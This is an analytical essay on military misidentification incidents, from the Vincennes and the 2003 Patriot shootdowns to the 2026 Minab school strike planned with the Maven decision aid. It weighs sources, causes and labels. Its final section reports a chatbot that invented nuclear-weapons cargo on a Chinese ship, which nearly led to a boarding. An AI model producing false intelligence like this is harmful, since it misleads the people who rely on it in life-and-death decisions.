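Crews who fear missing an attack sometimes fire on an aircraft that is not attacking. On 3 July 1988 an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In the opening weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew reported a descending fighter, although the ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. In the Patriot cases, the software misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles and the crews believed it. Both systems were highly automated, but nothing in the investigations suggests that either learned from data, so neither was AI.

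### The Vincennes: accurate data, false reports

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed it.

That morning the Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10.17 local time an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The Vincennes picked up the airliner on radar at once, 47 nautical miles away and approaching.

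The Vincennes carried Aegis, an automated system of radar, computers and displays that can follow many targets at once but cannot identify the type of aircraft it is tracking. The crew identified aircraft partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight, but about three minutes after take-off the ship's identification supervisor read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had left his query device aimed at Bandar Abbas airport for almost 90 seconds. The symbol he had selected moved with the airliner, but the device kept querying the area around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put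 that label on one of the command centre's large screens.

One officer said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He waited when it reached that distance because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would confirm it was an attacker. The crew kept sending warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, but the wording did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the civilian frequency.

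Rogers received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then he began to hear that it was descending. Investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with what crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 feet (one man), 7,700 feet (another) |
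| 12 | 12,370 | A report that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 feet, at a distance of 6 miles |

The same operator remembered altitudes of 12,000 feet at 25 miles and 7,800 feet at 10 miles, which would mean the aircraft was diving, but it was not. A supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at 6 miles. Fogarty found that this reading was real but was taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

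Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates over the ship's internal voice circuit even though his own screen showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had read out the shrinking distances and his listeners had taken them for altitudes, or that he had swapped the two numbers. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a man under stress, already sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously made the evidence fit.

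Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a later theory from Captain Kristen Dotterway. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number another American ship was using. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier, so anyone who still called up 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that doesn't exclude a mistake over 4474. His timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, a minute or two before the launch, and getting an aircraft 110 miles away. This makes Dotterway's theory possible, though it does not show that the coordinator made the same mistake.

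Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the radar first detected the airliner. He had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two guns had jammed, and to keep the other pointed at the gunboats the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books fell off the desks.

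### What the reviewers made of it

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, was harder on the captain's air-warfare adviser. The adviser could have seen the climb on his console, but he passed on the shouted reports without checking them. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he thought reliable. Crist sent him a letter of censure, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on the advice of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

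The reviewers disagreed about whether the false reports had mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it had been decisive. In his view, even the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and flying straight at a ship already in battle. If Crowe was right, no single error on board was necessary for the ship to fire, and the cause was the situation and the rules for dealing with it.

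There is some evidence against him. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. He saw it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because it was sending out no radar signals and would not pass close to him. Two of his crew had taken it for a civilian flight. But Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it, so its captain had less reason for alarm.

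The officials cleared the equipment of blame but still set about changing it. Fogarty and Crowe both asked for an option to show altitude in real time on the large screens, which lacked it. Fogarty also wanted the IFF device to follow the selected aircraft automatically. These changes make sense only if the displays had made the crew's errors more likely. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci also planned psychological tests for Aegis operators.

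### The Patriots: false data, trusting crews

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down both aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war it was used to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March a battery's software classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. About a week later, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

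The crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry that Ding quotes. The crew also had few ways to check whether the aircraft was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the military identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", and some batteries had only a poor connection to their own battalion headquarters. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and instructors had trained the operators to trust the software.

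The Board thought that this design would suit a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days of the war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amounted to one in about 20,000 sorties, but they were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. (Ding gives 3 in 12, apparently by counting the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft did the shooting.) The share was this high because attacks were rare, which is also why most missile warnings were false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements, and the automatic procedure might have been judged a success.

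The Army already knew from operational tests that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports what Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory found when it investigated how the shootdowns had become possible. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the warning never reached the training courses. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills", and commanders tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The official culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

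Twelve years of preparing mainly for ballistic missiles made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mostly against these missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

### Automation bias and its opposite

Hawley calls the operators' behaviour automation bias, and the general who commissioned his work spoke of "absolute trust in automation". The term fits the outcome but is a little unfair to the crews, because the ordinary means of checking were missing or unreliable. A lieutenant isn't being lazy if she trusts the software when her instructors have told her it does not make this mistake and she has a minute to act against what looks like a missile aimed at her own radar. Hawley warns against blaming the operators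 too much, and traces their failings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The Vincennes crew made something like the opposite error to the Patriot crews, since the officers believed a colleague over a machine that was right. But the air-warfare adviser trusted an excited petty officer for much the same reasons that the Patriot crews trusted their software. The source had been reliable before, and there seemed to be no time to check. An inquiry that looks only for excessive trust in machines will miss the same habit when the trusted source is a person.

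After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended more involvement by operators, and Hawley's team wanted soldiers, not the automated system, to make the final decision to fire. On the Vincennes people already had that control and used it to override good data, which suggests the opposite remedy. A better remedy for both cases would be to give the person who decides a second source that is quick to read and does not depend on the first. The Vincennes adviser had one in the altitude figure on his console, but it was displayed among other numbers and he didn't look at it. The Patriot crews had no dependable second source.

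The label also depends on whether a person decided to fire. Rogers selected the aircraft and turned the firing key, so the destruction of Flight 655 was a misread-trigger event and an unintended engagement, but not strictly an accidental event, although Crowe called it a "tragic and regrettable accident". The Tornado probably belongs in the same class, if the crew had a minute to decide and chose to fire. The F/A-18's label depends on whether an operator approved the shot or only failed to stop it, which is unclear from the public summaries. The F-16 incident was also a misread-trigger event, but in that case the pilot made the mistake, by misreading a harmless radar lock.

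### Ding's argument: errors in the buying of software

Ding, a political scientist, argues that both disasters began in the way the Pentagon buys software. Its contractors have typically used the "waterfall" method, in which they settle the requirements first, then design, write, test and deliver the program, in that order. Crews have little say until the last stages, when a basic change is very expensive or impossible. Designers miss some weaknesses because they do not know how crews will use the system, and other weaknesses remain because it is too late to fix them. As a result, crews may receive screens that are hard to read under pressure.

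An earlier Patriot failure shows how designers can misjudge the way crews will use a system. In February 1991 a battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect any crew to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

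Ding's account of the Vincennes relies mainly on Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer in the mid-1970s at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar, earlier systems. He wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. RCA left the indicator out, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on scratch pads, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the requirements by reading a document and then attending one meeting of a few hours.

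Ding also cites congressional auditors who found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of the threats in their tests. This evidence is valuable because the auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced what people told them. Fogarty's report, by contrast, refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the developer, so it is not evidence that RCA did well.

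Ding points out that Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, won a contract in 1985 to modernise the system's software and followed the waterfall method. Testers had already discovered that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault remained. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army sent the panel to the troops anyway because it had already spent the money.

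### How well it stands up against operator error

The argument is strongest for the Patriot, because the fault was in the software, and testers had found it but nobody had fixed it. More experienced operators could not have done much in a minute with an unreliable IFF system. But the way the Army bought the software does not explain everything. The Army's instructors could have taken an afternoon to warn operators about the known fault, whatever method the programmers used, but they did not. Hawley is also a major source for Ding's account, so the two should not count as independent sources. The Defense Science Board's findings are a better check. The Board criticised the software and the displays, but gave as much weight to the IFF equipment and the missing data links.

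"Ghost tracks", which may have been involved in the F/A-18 shootdown, fit Ding's theory less well. These are false missile tracks that can appear when several Patriot radars stand close together and follow the same aircraft. Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to find this fault in advance, and that it looks more like the unplanned interactions in Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

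For the Vincennes, operator error is harder to dismiss. The correct altitude was on the consoles, and at least one man needed only to look down to see it. An arrow showing a climb would have made the misreading less likely, especially for someone with only 20 seconds to spare, but it would not have helped an adviser who was not looking at his screen. The altitudes that crew members remembered from the final approach were also nearly all too low, as they would be if the men expected a dive, whereas overload from a bad screen should produce errors in both directions. Ding cites later researchers who favour information overload and clumsy displays over shared bias as the explanation. The recollections are weak evidence for either view, because investigators collected them after the crew had convinced itself that it had shot down a fighter.

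The IFF device may be better evidence for Ding's argument than the missing arrow. An operator could select a moving aircraft and, without noticing, keep querying the place it had left. Sailors might have found this design fault in an early trial near a busy airport. The fault probably produced the F-14 label on which the later mistakes depended.

The waterfall method also cannot explain by itself why this ship fired on this day. If American military software typically came from that method, then so did many systems that have never shot down an airliner. To test his theory, Ding needs cases in which the developers worked differently. He offers one, the planning software that the US Air Force used in the Kabul airlift of 2021. Its developers, who had consulted users throughout, fixed an outage within 12 hours. But this case concerns flight schedules rather than a decision to fire, and Ding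 acknowledges that it covers a single mission. His three accidents show that early design choices can make an operator's mistake much more likely, but not how many shootdowns a different way of buying software would have prevented.

These disputes also apply to newer systems. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, used the two Patriot shootdowns to draw lessons for more autonomous weapons. Aircraft are still mistaken for missiles. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Both aircrew ejected safely.

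### Early labels, from Flight 655 to Kuwait

The classification of the Vincennes incident changed several times within weeks. Twenty-five minutes after the ship's missiles hit, its crew reported shooting down an F-14, and the regional command soon repeated this as confirmed. Almost eight hours after the shootdown, the command still called the aircraft a "probable" F-14, while noting that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai.

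Crowe then gave the public an account of the airliner that Fogarty later contradicted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. The Vincennes had reported that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet, descending, with a speed of 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour), so the Pentagon's statement probably repeated the crew's errors. Iranian air traffic controllers, however, had received a routine report from the pilot as he climbed through 12,000 feet. Iran's government therefore had good reason to think that the Americans were lying, though they may only have been repeating the ship's report.

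According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, senior naval officers feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit the Aegis system, until leaked findings showed that investigators blamed its operators.

On 1 March 2026, the day of the drone attack on Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15 fighters. Nobody died, but the aircraft were worth nearly $250 million. Both governments acknowledged friendly fire and left the details to an investigation. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible. But the article also noted that the Wall Street Journal had already quoted unnamed sources who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot.

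New Lines questioned why software that looks for ballistic missiles would mistake an F-15 for one. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 shows that such a mistake is possible, which is probably part of why people suspected a Patriot so quickly, but it is not evidence of what happened to the F-15. The headline went even further beyond the evidence. Patriot is an automated system and a fighter has a pilot, but nothing in the article shows that AI played any part in the shootdown.

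As with the invented patrol drone, the cause determined whether to fix the Patriot software, which other countries also used, or the pilot's orders and training. Acting on the wrong explanation could also have been dangerous. If the pilot had made the mistake and commanders had responded by making their batteries slower to fire, they would have weakened their defences while Iran was attacking.

About a month later, one of the F-15 pilots was shot down again, this time by a surface-to-air missile over Iran. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) cites sources who describe the earlier loss as "Kuwaiti friendly fire". That label fits either explanation, because it identifies whose forces fired but not what an engineer or a training officer would need to fix.

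## The strike on the Minab school, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The crews who shot down Flight 655 and the Tornado had minutes at most to judge an apparent attacker. But the Minab building was on a target list that American staff had drawn up beforehand with the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled decision aid, and the missiles seem to have hit where the planners aimed them.

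Most of the public evidence about the planning comes from officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Bloomberg published their account in September, and the Los Angeles Times also ran it as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Articles such as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* repeat Bloomberg's findings and so do not confirm them.

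The inquiry's report remains unpublished, and by early December there was no news of its release. When Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced the inquiry in March, he promised to share its results, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In October his advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials had said for months that it was nearly complete.

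### The morning of the strike and the death toll

American officials say the air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor says the school was hit an hour later. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that school staff had started calling parents at about 10 a.m., asking them to collect their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that some parents were hurrying to the building when the missiles struck.

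Officials cited by Bloomberg counted two Tomahawks, but a July reconstruction by the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed the number of munitions as an open question. A photo caption published by Fox News describes two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that is right, investigators would also have to ask what commanders learned between the two.

Counts of the dead differ too. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a figure from UN and Iranian officials, and *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the total that the general prosecutor in Minab called final.

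| Who gave the figure | When | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | By 11 March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| UN and Iranian officials | By 24 March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Prosecutor in Minab | Early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg | September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's total consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. A UN fact-finding mission seems to use the same total. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the mission's count as at least 178 dead in two strikes, including 22 in another town, Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The US government has not confirmed any toll. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that she doubted the early figures, partly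 because local people spoke of 65 dead boys at what the press called a girls' school. The prosecutor lists even more boys, so the press may have described the school wrongly.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the building had once been inside the base. Livingstone cites satellite analysis that dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had also been online for years and had a colourful website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Anyone who compared the target entry with a recent image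 would have had good reason to stop.

Officials told Bloomberg that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Even if those remarks mentioned only new walls and not a school, they should have prompted a new review of the site if they had reached the people choosing targets.

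The old classification therefore survived. In March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (Time, 2026). They used these data to create the strike coordinates, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). The outdated data are the best-supported part of the story because this reporting came from a different news organization than Bloomberg's, six months earlier.

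It is less clear what the planners thought the building was. Officials cited by Bloomberg say the site was still classified as an IRGC facility. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether someone had confused the two. The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. These accounts may be partly compatible, since an old database entry can include a newer tip about a visitor. But the remedy depends on the error, with regular database reviews for an outdated description and better checks on informants and intercepts for a bad tip.

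In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. In the preceding weeks, staff had reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets. Each came with extensive intelligence, some of it several years old, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post.

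Each target goes through a sequence the military calls the kill chain. It traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and finally launch crews. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well each target served an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

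The software saved time in drawing up lists, which is a separate job from finding out what a building is used for. In principle, the time saved could have gone to verifying what was on the lists, but the order for a huge first day of strikes seems to have used it up.

### What Maven did and did not do

Maven is made by Palantir, the American company behind MetaConstellation. It combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture, and officers use it for tasks ranging from choosing targets to commanding forces. Maven is a decision aid, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons largely does not cover this type of software.

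Maven received the school site with an old classification as a naval base and recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. People had made that classification years earlier, when it was probably correct. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Maven mistook an image of the school for a naval base. Maven did not approve the strike or guide the missiles. It is unclear whether a trained model or a simple ranking rule produced the recommendation, and whether the screen showed how old the information was.

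Officials in the Los Angeles Times article said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which the officials called an overreliance on AI. It is also unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

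Palantir's denial is plausible in a narrow sense, since software has not malfunctioned if it misses old data that nobody asked it to check for. But after the strike, the company gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The check that Centcom staff had imagined could therefore be built, at least in some form. The reviewers of the Vincennes shootdown had similarly cleared the equipment of blame and then asked for changes to it.

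The Patriot crews of 2003 wrongly believed that their software would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Centcom staff were mistaken about a safeguard, and their mistake may have been harder to spot because a missing warning looks the same as a clean result. Palantir employees worked inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company and its users had plenty of opportunity to compare their assumptions.

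### Old data, overreliance, haste and missing reviewers

The officials described an accumulation of small failures, with no single catastrophic decision. The earliest was outdated data, and without the old entry nobody would have had a reason to propose the building as a target. But a large intelligence database will always contain some old entries, which is why armed forces check targets before striking them. The other explanations address why nobody took the school off the list.

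The evidence for overreliance on Maven is weaker because it comes only from Bloomberg's anonymous officials. They may have reasons to shift attention to a contractor, just as Palantir has reasons to deny any part in the strike. The staff's expectation did harm only if it led someone to skip a check they would otherwise have made. Investigators would need testimony from the people who handled this target to establish that.

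The order for speed came from above Centcom. It explains well why many people in the chain might have missed the same thing, but commanders could have met a demand for 1,000 targets by putting the best-verified ones first.

Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. Their staff fell by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, and a school seems an obvious thing for them to find, but it is unclear whether they would have raised questions about this one.

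These explanations are less like rivals than like factors in a multiplication:

expected wrong strikes = number of targets × share with outdated entries × share of those that checks miss

As an invented example, suppose planners have a list of 1,000 targets, 1 entry in 200 is dangerously out of date, and checks catch four of every five bad entries. Of the five bad entries, one gets through. If haste and staff cuts mean the checks catch only two in five, three get through. An order for more targets increases the number of bad entries and probably also the share that the checks miss, because the same people have less time for each target. Either clean data or perfect checks would prevent all these mistaken strikes, so it makes little sense to call one of them "the" cause.

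Two former officials have put the responsibility on people. NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) reports that a former director of the CIA said he believed a human had decided on the strike, with AI helping with the targeting. His statement does not rule out overreliance on AI, although NDTV presents it as a rejection of those reports, because a person can make the decision and still rely too heavily on software. He also cited no findings from the inquiry. Mark Esper, a Secretary of Defense in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that "we should acknowledge our mistakes and fix it".

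Whether the strike was an AI-triggered incident depends on what would have happened without Maven. American records had listed the site as a military compound for years, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list, so staff working by hand might have chosen the same building. They might also have reached it days later, or noticed the playground while working more slowly. On present evidence, the strike was AI-assisted, but it is unproven that AI triggered it, even though the OECD's collection of AI incidents includes it. Maven's logs might settle the question if they record how the site ranked and who opened its file.

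### Why "accident" is a poor label

The weapons did not fail. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, and the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. If planners picked the building, the strike was not accidental in the strict sense, as it would have been if a missile meant for the arms depot had gone astray.

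The strike was an unintended engagement, assuming that the planners did not know they were attacking a school. That term leaves the cause to be recorded separately. The other three labels suit most incidents but not this one. The strike was not a misread-trigger event, because the United States was not responding to a real or perceived hostile act at the school. The planners were wrong about what the site was, in an attack that was going ahead anyway. "Escalatory" is doubtful because the war was already an hour old and the public record does not show that Iran fought differently because of the school.

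American statements have been less careful. President Trump first blamed Iran, although fragments at the site came from a Tomahawk, a weapon Iran is not known to have. The military preliminarily labelled the strike a "targeting error", according to Turse (2026) in *Pentagon Report*. In June Trump said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. But late that month he told reporters he did not think the United States had done it.

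In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) had predicted in April that the government would eventually call the strike some version of a "tragic accident". Officials had called a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility a "tragic incident" and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul a "tragic mistake". Crootof thinks that such phrases make preventable deaths sound like bad luck. The Pentagon already knew how these mistakes happen, because a study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. It had then written a plan and a formal policy and hired about 166 people to carry them out. Hegseth scrapped the policies and cut the posts. (A 90 per cent cut would leave about 17, which agrees with Bloomberg's figure.) If the strike followed from those decisions, calling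 it an accident omits the choices that led to it.

Crootof expects blaming AI to have much the same effect. When she wrote, people were speculating about whether Claude Gov, an AI model that the American company Anthropic makes for defence work, was involved, because the strike came days after a public quarrel between the company and the Pentagon. She argued that the problem was how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not AI was involved. AI can make a poor process worse by spreading the effects of bad data faster and adding unearned confidence, but replacing the software would not change the process.

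Most of Bloomberg's later reporting supports her, especially its account of the dismantled teams. Her claim that the cuts led to the deaths is weaker. She treats it as settled ("The dead schoolgirls paid the price"), but the Pentagon's own investigators do not. One of her examples also contains an important error. She writes that the Vincennes's computer system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it, but the crew had supplied that label and disregarded the system's correct altitude data.

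Crootof herself writes of "accidents in war" throughout. This is reasonable, because an event can be both unintended and preventable, as most road accidents are. She objects to officials who say "accident" and consider the matter closed. Neither international nor domestic law currently provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians. Crootof wants victims compensated without proof of a crime, partly because this would give armed forces a reason to learn from their mistakes.

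### The UN mission's legal finding

On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The missile was precise and hit its aim point, but under the law of war an attack can still be indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

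The mission also found that the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times. It called this recklessness and said it went beyond negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the finding as one of intentional targeting. This is correct in that the building was targeted intentionally, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that the United States wanted to hit a school. Recklessness requires only knowingly taking the risk that the building was civilian.

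This legal finding concerns whether the United States did what the law required before it fired, given what it knew. An inquiry into cause looks for the change that would have prevented the strike, so it can give different weight to the same failure. For example, an attacker who skips a feasible check can be acting recklessly even if the check would have found nothing, so the omission of the civilian-harm review may matter a great deal in law and hardly at all as a cause. The analyst's unconnected note of 2019 may matter more as a cause than in law. It may have been the best chance to save the school, but if nobody in the targeting chain ever saw it, it is weak evidence of what those people knew.

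The legal finding would be the same if the old classification had come from a paper file with no software involved. It therefore can't be used to show that Maven contributed, or by Palantir to show that it didn't. The mission also attributes awareness of the risk to "the US" as a whole. That may be enough to hold a state responsible, but an engineer or a commander can't learn from it who had the doubt or why it went no further.

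The finding is also provisional because it rests on "reasonable grounds to believe". This is the usual standard for UN investigations, as the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran noted in 2025, and it is lower than the proof a criminal court would need. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

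Iran's government draws a harsher conclusion from some of the same facts. The Iranian Embassy in Finland argues that precision weapons hit the school as a distinct target, so the attackers must have meant to hit the school itself. Al Jazeera also concluded that the strike pattern might raise the question of deliberate targeting, since the school had been visibly separate from the base for at least ten years. The inference is weak if planners never looked at a recent image, but outsiders can't check whether they did. Accurate weapons also make a mistake harder to believe, because a direct hit on a school looks deliberate.

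The inquiry has not been published, and Washington has offered Tehran no detailed alternative to that reading. In November Iran's embassy in South Africa posted "We will find you" above an earlier message that accused two American naval officers of ordering the launch. Even if the accusation is accurate, launch crews act at the end of the kill chain, and this launch came years after the wall was built and long after the outdated entry should have been corrected.

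## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board it. Just before the operation, officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The chatbot apparently produced the false information itself, whereas at Minab, during the same war, people had supplied the false information years before Maven recommended the site as a target. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

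### What CNN's sources described

According to the Indian Express's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified nuclear weapons components in the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the basis of the report and stopped the operation.

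Some parts of this account have more support than others. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) repeated CNN's count of the sources for each claim.

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding team |
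| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Accounts from four people are fairly good evidence that there was a plan to intercept the ship. They would be weaker evidence if all four had heard about it in the same briefing. Similarly, the command posts in 1979 did not confirm one another, since they all showed the same test data.

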